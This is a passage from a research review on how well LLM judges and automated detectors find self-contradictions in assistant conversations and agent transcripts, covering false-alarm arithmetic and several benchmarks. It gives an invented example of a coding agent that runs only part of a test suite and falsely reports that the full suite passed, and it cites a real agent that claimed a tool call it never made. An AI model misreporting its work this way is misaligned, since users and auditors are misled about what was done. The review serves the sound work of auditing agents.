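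It is also unclear how many of the reported errors are real. In a separate test on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 550 of them with a precision of 88.4%. This implies about 72 false alarms, or 0.36 per story, which is four times the rate at which it reported errors of any kind in GPT-5's stories. So either the checker behaved differently on the two sets, or some of the 72 were real errors that nobody had planted. If it raised false alarms in GPT-5's stories at even a tenth of that rate, they would make up 40% of its reports there. Human checking would not easily resolve this, because two professional writers who read the test stories found only 17.1% of the planted errors.

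*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest study of conversations. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. One category covers conversations in which the assistant contradicts itself, and they describe it as infrequent. But the user sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, so no two replies could conflict in those.

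Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the users' messages. The new answers contained far fewer failures overall. Each was a reply to a single message, though, so they can't show whether newer models contradict themselves less over a long conversation. A follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, extends the labelling to conversations up to July 2025, but its newest model is GPT-4.1-mini.

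Some benchmarks now check the long reports that AI research agents write. *TVIR* (2026) counts a contradiction when statements in a report can't all be true and the report doesn't explain the conflict, which is close to the definition used here. *ReportLogic* (2026) looked at reports that often lost in its comparisons and found figures that seemed reasonable individually but were inconsistent with each other. That analysis is qualitative and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

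Nobody appears to have published a human-checked rate of self-contradiction for current assistants in ordinary conversations of many turns. Any such rate would also depend on how many annotators must agree that a response is a contradiction. In Sato and colleagues' preliminary test with random questions, requiring four of the ten annotators to say so, instead of one, lowered the rate from 35.1% to 1.4%.

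### From one reply to a whole transcript

Small error rates accumulate over a conversation, as *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) points out about the faults of the four chatbots it evaluated. About 10% of the bots' responses ignored the user, and other faults were similarly common, so most 30-turn conversations contained several faults.

A detector's false alarms accumulate in the same way. If it checks m consistent replies with a false-positive rate of f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^m. In a transcript of 200 turns, half of them by the assistant, a false-positive rate of 8% gives about eight false alarms, and nearly every consistent transcript gets at least one. If 1% of replies are contradictory, about 63% of such transcripts contain a contradiction, but having at least one flag doesn't help identify which ones. To flag only 5% of consistent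 transcripts, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per reply.

False flags also add up quickly when a detector compares statements in pairs, because n turns form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 19,900 for a transcript of 200 turns. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of consistent pairs, comparing the last turn with the 199 before it has a 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 18%, chance of producing at least one false flag. Comparing all the pairs produces about 20.

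Real errors are unlikely to be independent. One vaguely worded turn may seem to conflict with many others, which would concentrate the false flags on fewer turns and make the 18% too high. The expected total of 20 would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on independence.

Doubling the length of a transcript roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In the stories that Li, Guo and colleagues studied, the number of reported errors grew only about in proportion to length. If contradictions in conversations do the same, the share of contradictory pairs roughly halves each time the length doubles. In a 200-turn transcript with two contradictions, about 0.01% of pairs are contradictory. A detector that found 87% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other pairs would have a precision of about 8%.

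A language model that reads the whole transcript at once doesn't have to judge each pair separately, but it may overlook contradictions. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a judge reads a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it lists grows far more slowly than the story. The paper proposes having the judge list errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking that passage against everything before it.

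Covering a whole transcript this way would mean repeating the check on each stretch, so false alarms would again accumulate. With ten stretches and an 8% chance of a false alarm in each, 57% of consistent transcripts would get at least one.

### Thresholds and second checks

Raising the threshold for a flag lowers recall but can lower the false-positive rate much more. One version of the *VISTA* method with DeepSeek-V3, which reads the dialogue history without the list of earlier claims, also has low recall and few false positives, although not because of a raised threshold. It found only 33.6% of the contradictions, but its precision was 97.7%, with two false alarms on 250 consistent dialogues.

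Checking every flag a second time is another way to remove false alarms. If the two checks made independent errors, the combined recall would be the product of their recalls, and the combined false-positive rate would be the product of their false-positive rates. The table shows the effect on 10,000 replies that include 100 contradictions. The two rows with a second check are hypothetical.

| Detector | Contradictions found | False alarms | Precision |
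|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one check | 87 | 792 | 10% |
| GPT-5, second check with independent errors | 75 | 63 | 54% |
| GPT-5, second check that keeps 95% of correct flags and half of the false ones | 82 | 396 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, cautious version | 34 | 79 | 30% |

The last row is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms. A true false-positive rate between about 0.2% and 3% would be consistent with that count, so the precision could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

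A model that checks its own answer is likely to repeat some of its mistakes, so the errors in the answer and the check can't be expected to be independent. If one document in a hundred contradicted itself, the self-criticism that Tan and colleagues tested would raise GPT-4o's precision from 1.9% to only 4.5%, even though it cut false alarms by almost two thirds.

In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) applied several filters and a second check to 123 company privacy policies. He paired each commitment in a policy with each description of what the company does with data, looking for cases such as a policy that promises not to sell personal information but elsewhere describes disclosing it to advertising partners. Both statements may be defensible, so this standard is looser than the one used here.

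| Stage | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| All pairs of a commitment and a practice | 95,585 |
| Same kind of topic, actor and activity | 15,112 |
| Similar enough in meaning to compare | 3,965 |
| Flagged by an NLI classifier | 704 |
| Sent to three LLM judges | 293 |
| Confirmed by at least two judges | 32 |

The judges rejected 89% of the pairs they saw, so a second check can remove most of a classifier's flags. But an earlier filter, which dropped 441 flagged pairs whose meanings were not similar enough before the judges saw them, was poorly targeted. When Brackin repeated the study with different models and without this similarity threshold, the judges confirmed the less similar pairs at a rate of the same order as the more similar ones. Including them raised the share of policies with a confirmed contradiction from 13.0% to 20.3%.

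Another filter removed practices that matched standard exceptions, such as sharing data with service providers. An earlier version of the method had sent the judges 30 pairs of this kind, and the judges confirmed eight (27%) as contradictions, compared with 9.5% of the other pairs. Either the filter discards real contradictions or the judges tend to accept false ones of this type. No human experts checked the verdicts, so the study can't determine which, and the precision of the final 32 is unknown.

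Agreement between models is a poor substitute for such checks. In their study of ChatGPT conversations, Potts and Sudhof had models tag each turn for signals such as the assistant acknowledging a correction. Two models then classified the failures from a summary of these tags, without seeing the conversation. Their agreement on the type of failure (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, compared with 0.52 when they read only the conversations. But both models worked from the same summary, so an error in it could lead them to the same wrong answer.

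### Comparing models, sorting transcripts and judging one

Whether a precision of 10% is good enough depends on the use.

To compare two models, a researcher needs the average rate of contradictions and not the truth of any single flag. If q is the share of replies that the detector flags, the estimated base rate is

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

With GPT-5's rates, the detector would flag 8.8% of replies from a model that contradicts itself in 1% of them, and 9.6% from a model that does so in 2%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 21,000 replies from each model, which is feasible for an automated test. A larger sample doesn't help if the detector raises more false alarms on one model's style than on the other's. If its false-positive rate were 8% for one model and 9% for the other, the flagged rates of two equally consistent models would differ by slightly more than that 0.8-point gap.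 The detector that Nie and colleagues tested ranked chatbots much as people did, but those bots were closely related. Having people label a sample of consistent replies from each model would show whether the false-positive rates differ.

Someone sorting transcripts for human review can tolerate many false alarms. In the example of 10,000 replies, a reviewer who read the 879 that GPT-5 flagged would find 87 contradictions, while 879 randomly chosen replies would contain about nine. If the detector gives a confidence score, the reviewer can start with the highest-scoring replies and stop when too few of them turn out to be contradictions.

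AUC gives only a rough idea of how well this would work. With the DECODE-trained detector's AUC of 87.16%, a contradiction would on average rank below about 1,270 of the 9,900 consistent replies. Some contradictions might still be at the top of the list, but AUC doesn't measure how many. A more useful figure here is the number of real contradictions among the top 100 or 500 replies. Sorting whole transcripts by their number of flags, or by their single most suspicious reply, would also push long transcripts to the top regardless of how consistent they are.

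Judging a single transcript is the most demanding use because errors can't average out over many cases. If one flag in ten is right, a flag justifies reading the two statements but doesn't establish that the assistant contradicted itself. Quoted evidence helps because a person can often use it to check a suspected contradiction without rereading the whole conversation.

The absence of flags can be weak evidence too. The cautious DeepSeek-V3 detector would miss a contradiction about two thirds of the time, so if a transcript contains either one contradiction or none, finding no flags lowers the odds of a contradiction by only about a third. GPT-5 misses far fewer contradictions, but with a false-positive rate of 8% per reply, it would almost always flag something in a transcript with 100 assistant replies, even if the transcript contained no contradictions.

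## Evidence from assistant conversations and agent transcripts

Most of the dialogue tests described so far use small talk, much of it from chatbots that are several years old. Assistants now also answer series of questions about documents, and agents carry out tasks by running code, searching the web and editing files. Tests on this material are closer to real use, but they mix contradictions with many other faults, so their overall scores are a weaker measure of contradiction.

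### Subtle contradictions in conversations about a document

*RankJudge* gives an LLM judge two conversations in which an assistant answers questions about the same source material, taken from machine learning papers, biomedical research or companies' annual reports. One turn in one of the conversations contains a flaw. The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three answers are right. With five turns per conversation, a random guess would have a 1 in 70 chance of being right.

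Self-contradiction is one of seven types of flaw. The others are evading the question, organizing a response so poorly that the answer is hard to find, making up an answer, forgetting an instruction, failing to ask what an ambiguous question means, and refusing to answer a question when the source contains the answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the one passage that differs. For contradictions, GPT-5.5 was told to word the later claim differently from the earlier one. In the conversation that the answer key counts as better, the assistant has to stay consistent or, if it changes its position, say what changed and why.

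GPT-5.5 was given the intended location of the flaw and then checked each pair, and 96 of the 132 contradiction pairs passed. The researchers removed pairs on which all 21 judges got the same result, pairs they had found to be mislabelled or ambiguous, and the hardest 5% of the rest. This left 652 pairs, 88 of them with a contradiction.

These filters probably make the test easier. GPT-5.5 will have rejected some contradictions that it couldn't recognize even when given their locations, and the last filter removes pairs because judges fail on them. But a manual check of 120 pairs supports the last filter. It found problems with 17, mostly among the pairs that were hardest for judges.

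*RankJudge* reports ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. A judge's rating rises when it gets a pair right, and a pair's rating rises when judges get it wrong. If a judge has rating j and a pair has rating q, the judge's chance of getting the pair right is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((q − j)/400))

Made-up answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest flaws, with a median rating of 849. Muddled structure (1475) and failing to ask for clarification (1525) were the hardest. Contradictions fell between these extremes, so the last two columns of the table, calculated from the published ratings, give a range for the typical contradiction.

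| Judge | Rating | Chance on a pair rated 849 | Chance on a pair rated 1475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 99.7% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 99% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1307 | 93% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 2% |

By this calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro would fully identify a typical contradiction at least 94% of the time. GPT-5.5's rating is less reliable because GPT-5.5 also wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other judges kept almost the same order.

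Contradictions separated strong judges from weak ones better than some other flaws did. All 21 judges got the same result on only 2 of the 96 contradiction pairs, compared with 52 of the 156 pairs with a made-up answer. The weakest judges often labelled contradictions as evasion, which earned no credit even if they picked the right turn. The overall ranking stayed nearly the same when judges no longer had to name the type of flaw (rank correlation 0.97), so this mislabelling doesn't explain it.

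Better prompts didn't help much on *RankJudge* either. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. On ContraDoc, changing the prompt made more difference than changing the model. One possible reason is that *RankJudge* tells the judge that there is a flaw, whereas the ContraDoc prompts mainly changed how readily a model reported one.

Because every pair contains exactly one flawed conversation, the ratings also don't measure how often a judge would raise a false alarm. In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary use, each judge read one conversation at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than four points higher on average than the flawed ones, but the difference was less than one point for the three weakest judges. The ranking of judges was similar to that in the main test, with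 a correlation of 0.81.

### A graph of what the assistant has said

*SKG-Eval* replaces the judge's reading of the whole history with a record of the assistant's earlier claims. It processes each reply in four steps:

1. A small language model turns the reply into triples, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). It also labels each triple as a statement, advice or a hypothesis, and notes whether several values could be true at once. A person can have several hobbies, for instance, but only one birthplace.
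2. A program adds the triples to a graph, in which people, things and ideas are points and the relations between them are links. It merges names with very similar meanings, so that later claims about the same thing connect to the same point.
3. If the user has asked for a change, the program sets aside the earlier claims that the change replaces.
4. The program compares each new claim with the remaining earlier claims about the same thing. It looks for a negation in only one of them, verbs with opposite meanings, different numbers, or different values where only one can be true.

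Each of these rules has a confidence, 0.95 for a negation and 0.92 for a numerical conflict. The reply's consistency score is 1 minus the highest confidence among the rules that apply. The method combines this score with scores for relevance and for how well the reply connects to the earlier conversation.

In the paper's example, an assistant says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, and three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The program connects "metabolic rate" to "metabolism" and finds a negation in only one of the claims, so consistency is 0.05. With relevance at 0.80 and connection at 1, the overall score is

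0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615

This score would be just above the pass mark of 0.60 even though the assistant flatly contradicted itself, so the method caps the overall score at 0.40 whenever consistency is below 0.60.

The same four-turn example from the paper shows a problem with that rule. Between the two conflicting replies, the assistant says that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source, which doesn't conflict with anything it said before. The method still treats this reply as a mild conflict and gives it a consistency of 0.55. If the cap works as described, the reply should fail, which would be a false alarm, but the paper reports that it passes.

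*SKG-Eval* achieved an average F1 of 79.8% on conversations with planted contradictions and changes of topic, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4o reading the full history. However, the developers built only six conversations, and designed each to exercise one part of the method. When they switched off the negation rule, the F1 on negations fell from 89% to 41%, below GPT-4o's 62%. The method's lead therefore depends heavily on having a rule for each kind of contradiction. According to the paper, the method may miss contradictions that need background knowledge to recognize.

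The scores are hard to interpret. If a conversation contains one planted error, a single run can give an F1 of 100%, 67%, 50% or lower, but not 89%, so the published figures must combine several runs or conversations.

The developers also used the six conversations to rank six language models. They report that *SKG-Eval* put the models in the same order as people did, and that an LLM judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.73 with the human ranking (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). But the judge's published scores give a tau of 0.33. Even if the lower figure is right, six conversations are too few to establish which evaluator ranks models better.

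Scoring 1,000 turns cost $0.71 with *SKG-Eval*, compared with $27.10 when GPT-4o read the history. Once the language model has extracted the triples, the rest of the calculation gives the same result every time, and the program can show which two claims triggered a rule.

### How an agent's transcript differs from a dialogue

An agent's transcript contains the agent's messages, the commands it ran and the results that came back. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair some date-handling software, and this happens (the example is invented):

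1. The agent runs all 44 tests, and three fail.
2. It writes that three tests fail because of a time-zone error.
3. It reads the code, writes that it was wrong about the time zones and that the fault is in the leap-year code, and edits that code.
4. It writes that it will rerun the full test suite, but its command runs only 12 tests. One of them fails.
5. It tells the user that the full suite ran and no tests fail.

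A detector that compares only the agent's messages could easily get this transcript wrong. It might flag "three tests fail" and "no tests fail" as a contradiction, but the edit could have changed the number of failures between the two messages. It might also flag the two explanations of the fault, although the agent openly withdrew the first one. It would miss both real problems because the agent's promise to run the full suite is consistent with its report that the suite ran. In step 4, the agent's command doesn't match its stated intention, and in step 5, its report conflicts with the test results.

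Whether these real problems count as self-contradictions depends on what counts as the document. The agent's false report that the software works contradicts the test results, which are part of the same document if the whole transcript counts, but a separate source if only the agent's own statements do. This conflict matters more to someone auditing the agent than most inconsistencies between its messages, because the user would believe that the software works.

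The methods for handling changes in dialogue don't fully cover such cases. *SKG-Eval* sets earlier claims aside only when the user's message asks for a change. It makes no exception for an agent that corrects itself or changes a file, so it could treat steps 2 and 3 as a conflict. A detector for transcripts needs to account for when each statement applied and what the agent did in between.

Mismatches like the one in step 4 occur in practice. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a real agent that wrote, "I'll now call search_agent with this detailed task." Its code only printed the task description and never called the search agent.

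### Error labels in real transcripts

TRAIL contains 148 transcripts with 841 labelled errors. Most of the transcripts come from a system of two agents that answered research questions by searching the web. The rest come from a single agent that tried to fix bugs in open-source software. Each transcript consists of spans, which are records of single operations such as a call to a language model or a tool. Annotators marked the span where each error occurred, quoted the evidence, described the problem and chose one of more than 20 error types.

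There is no error type for contradiction. The annotators labelled the mismatch in the search-agent example a tool selection error. Other conflicts could count as a misreading of a tool's output, a made-up tool result or a failure to keep track of earlier information, but each of these types also covers errors that involve no contradiction, so the number of contradictions among the 841 errors is unknown. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions account for 353 of the errors, or 42%.

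The agents made these errors themselves, but the researchers gave the coding agent output length limits and prompts that forced it to explore, partly to produce more errors. The research agents ran on o3-mini and the coding agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the collection shows how agents failed in early 2025.

Labelling each transcript took about two hours, with four rounds of checking. In a sample of 63 transcripts, reviewers changed the labels on 5–6% of spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as high agreement, but reviewers may be more likely to accept a label they can already see than to choose the same one from scratch.

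The transcripts are also far longer than the documents in earlier tests. In their raw form, the research transcripts average 287,000 tokens and the coding transcripts 617,000, compared with a median of 35,000 in FIND. Much of the transcripts' length is formatting and repeated information from the logging software. Since 144 of the 148 transcripts contain an error, a yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript contains one would be as uninformative as it is for FIND's documents.

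Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, presented Who&When, a dataset of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, it labels the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best of three methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

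Who&When doesn't record error types, so it can't show how often contradictions caused the failures. Its labels would also omit harmless contradictions. Because all the tasks failed, the dataset can't show how often a detector would flag an agent as at fault in a successful run.

Other collections have similar limits. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentRx and MAST. AgentRx covers 115 failed runs, with nine types of error, and also leaves out successful runs. MAST sorts failures in 200 multi-agent runs into 14 types.

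### How well models find errors in transcripts

In the 2025 results on TRAIL, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it got both the location and the type of an error right only 18.3% of the time on research transcripts and 5.0% on coding transcripts. Results varied widely among the types of error most likely to include contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 67% on misread tool outputs, but nearly every model scored zero on failures to keep track of earlier information, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 18%.

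Madvil and colleagues tested three newer models in 2026. They also tested a method developed by their company, Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. The table includes Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 results for comparison.

| Judge | Research: type (F1) | Research: location | Research: both | Coding: type (F1) | Coding: location | Coding: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepchecks method with GPT-5.4 | 54.7% | 82.3% | 61.6% | 69.8% | 86.0% | 63.8% |
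| GPT-5.4 | 43.4% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 50.4% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.2% | 33.6% | 10.6% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.8% | 25.9% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 54.6% | 18.3% | 14.8% | 23.8% | 5.0% |

The model read the whole transcript at once and listed the errors, except in the Deepchecks method. The newer models' scores leave out transcripts that were too long for them, including 22.6% of the coding transcripts for GPT-5.4.

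The location scores of these plain judges are suspiciously low. Madvil and colleagues define the score as the share of flagged spans that the annotators also marked. Annotators marked 383 of 977 spans in the research transcripts and 192 of 1,010 in the coding transcripts, so a judge that flagged spans at random should score about 39% and 19%. All three newer models scored below those rates.

The judges probably often gave the wrong identifier for the span, which is a string of 16 letters and digits, or named a larger operation that contained the error. They are unlikely to be worse than chance at noticing errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results support this, because it scored exactly zero at locating errors in coding transcripts but reached an F1 of 41% on error types in the same transcripts. Type scores are easier to earn, though, since a judge can get some types right by guessing the most common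 errors.

The Deepchecks method examines each span separately and attaches its verdict to the span it has just read, so it can't give the wrong identifier. It then checks the whole run for problems such as repeated tool calls or departures from the plan. Madvil and colleagues conclude from the large improvement that the evaluation method, not the model, is the bottleneck. Avoiding wrong identifiers may account for some of the improvement but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the method's location scores are also far above chance and its type scores are 11 and 19 points higher than those of GPT-5.4 alone.

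The method's recall is less clear. Location accuracy does not count errors that a judge misses, so a judge that flagged only one obvious error in each transcript could score 100%.

Madvil and colleagues illustrate the two levels of checking with an agent that had to find airflow figures for two items in a YouTube video but invented them instead. Both levels caught the invented figures. The separate checks also caught a badly formed tool call, while the check on the whole run caught poor search results and the agent's failure to adapt after repeated errors.

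The check on the whole run is essential for finding contradictions between spans that are far apart. In the date-handling example, the false report in step 5 looks fine until a detector compares it with the test results in step 4. In *VISTA*, GPT-5 likewise missed most contradictions in dialogue when it checked claims without the conversation.

### Whether benchmark scores predict detection in practice

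The most direct way to check whether benchmark results carry over to real transcripts is to run the same detectors on both, using transcripts in which people have labelled the contradictions. Nie and colleagues did this for chatbots from 2020, and the detector that did best on their main test was not the best on the bots' conversations. Who&When and TRAIL can't be used to run the same test for agents, because neither labels contradictions. The two remaining comparisons are indirect, and they support different conclusions.

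The *SKG-Eval* experiments tested five evaluators on the planted errors and on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, where the researchers measured how closely each evaluator's scores followed human ratings.

| Evaluator | F1 on planted errors | Correlation with ratings of single turns | Correlation with ratings of whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECoh, a small coherence model | 38.2% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
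| GPT-4o with the DeepEval software | 41.8% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, current turn only | 47.8% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 60.4% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| *SKG-Eval* | 79.8% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The evaluators rank in the same order on planted errors as on human ratings of single turns, and in nearly the same order on human ratings of whole conversations. This suggests that skill at finding planted errors carries over to longer conversations. However, the human ratings measure overall quality, so an evaluator could do well on them without noticing contradictions. Access to the conversation history probably also helps on both tests, and three of the five evaluators use the same model.

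The other comparison uses the three models that appear in both *RankJudge* and the 2026 results on TRAIL. *RankJudge* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On TRAIL, their scores for naming the type of error are in the opposite order for both research and coding transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also last of the three on research transcripts by every measure.

With only three models, a complete reversal of their ranking would happen by chance one time in six. Both tests mostly measure faults other than contradiction, and the models may have used different reasoning settings. The low location scores suggest that TRAIL partly tests whether a model can handle very long log files. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on research transcripts, possibly because the two research teams ran the test differently.

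A high score on subtle contradictions in short conversations is some evidence that a model can compare an assistant's statements with each other. It is much weaker evidence that the model can search an agent's transcript for contradictions, because there it must also match claims to tool results and keep track of what has changed. Of the three models, the one with the highest *RankJudge* rating was the worst at naming the types of error in TRAIL.

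Relabelling TRAIL would test this directly with relatively little work, since each of its 841 errors already has quoted evidence and a description. Annotators could mark which errors are contradictions and separate conflicts between the agent's own statements from conflicts with its actions or with tool results. They would also need to mark honest corrections and facts that changed during the task, so that a detector's false alarms on these can be told apart from its other mistakes.
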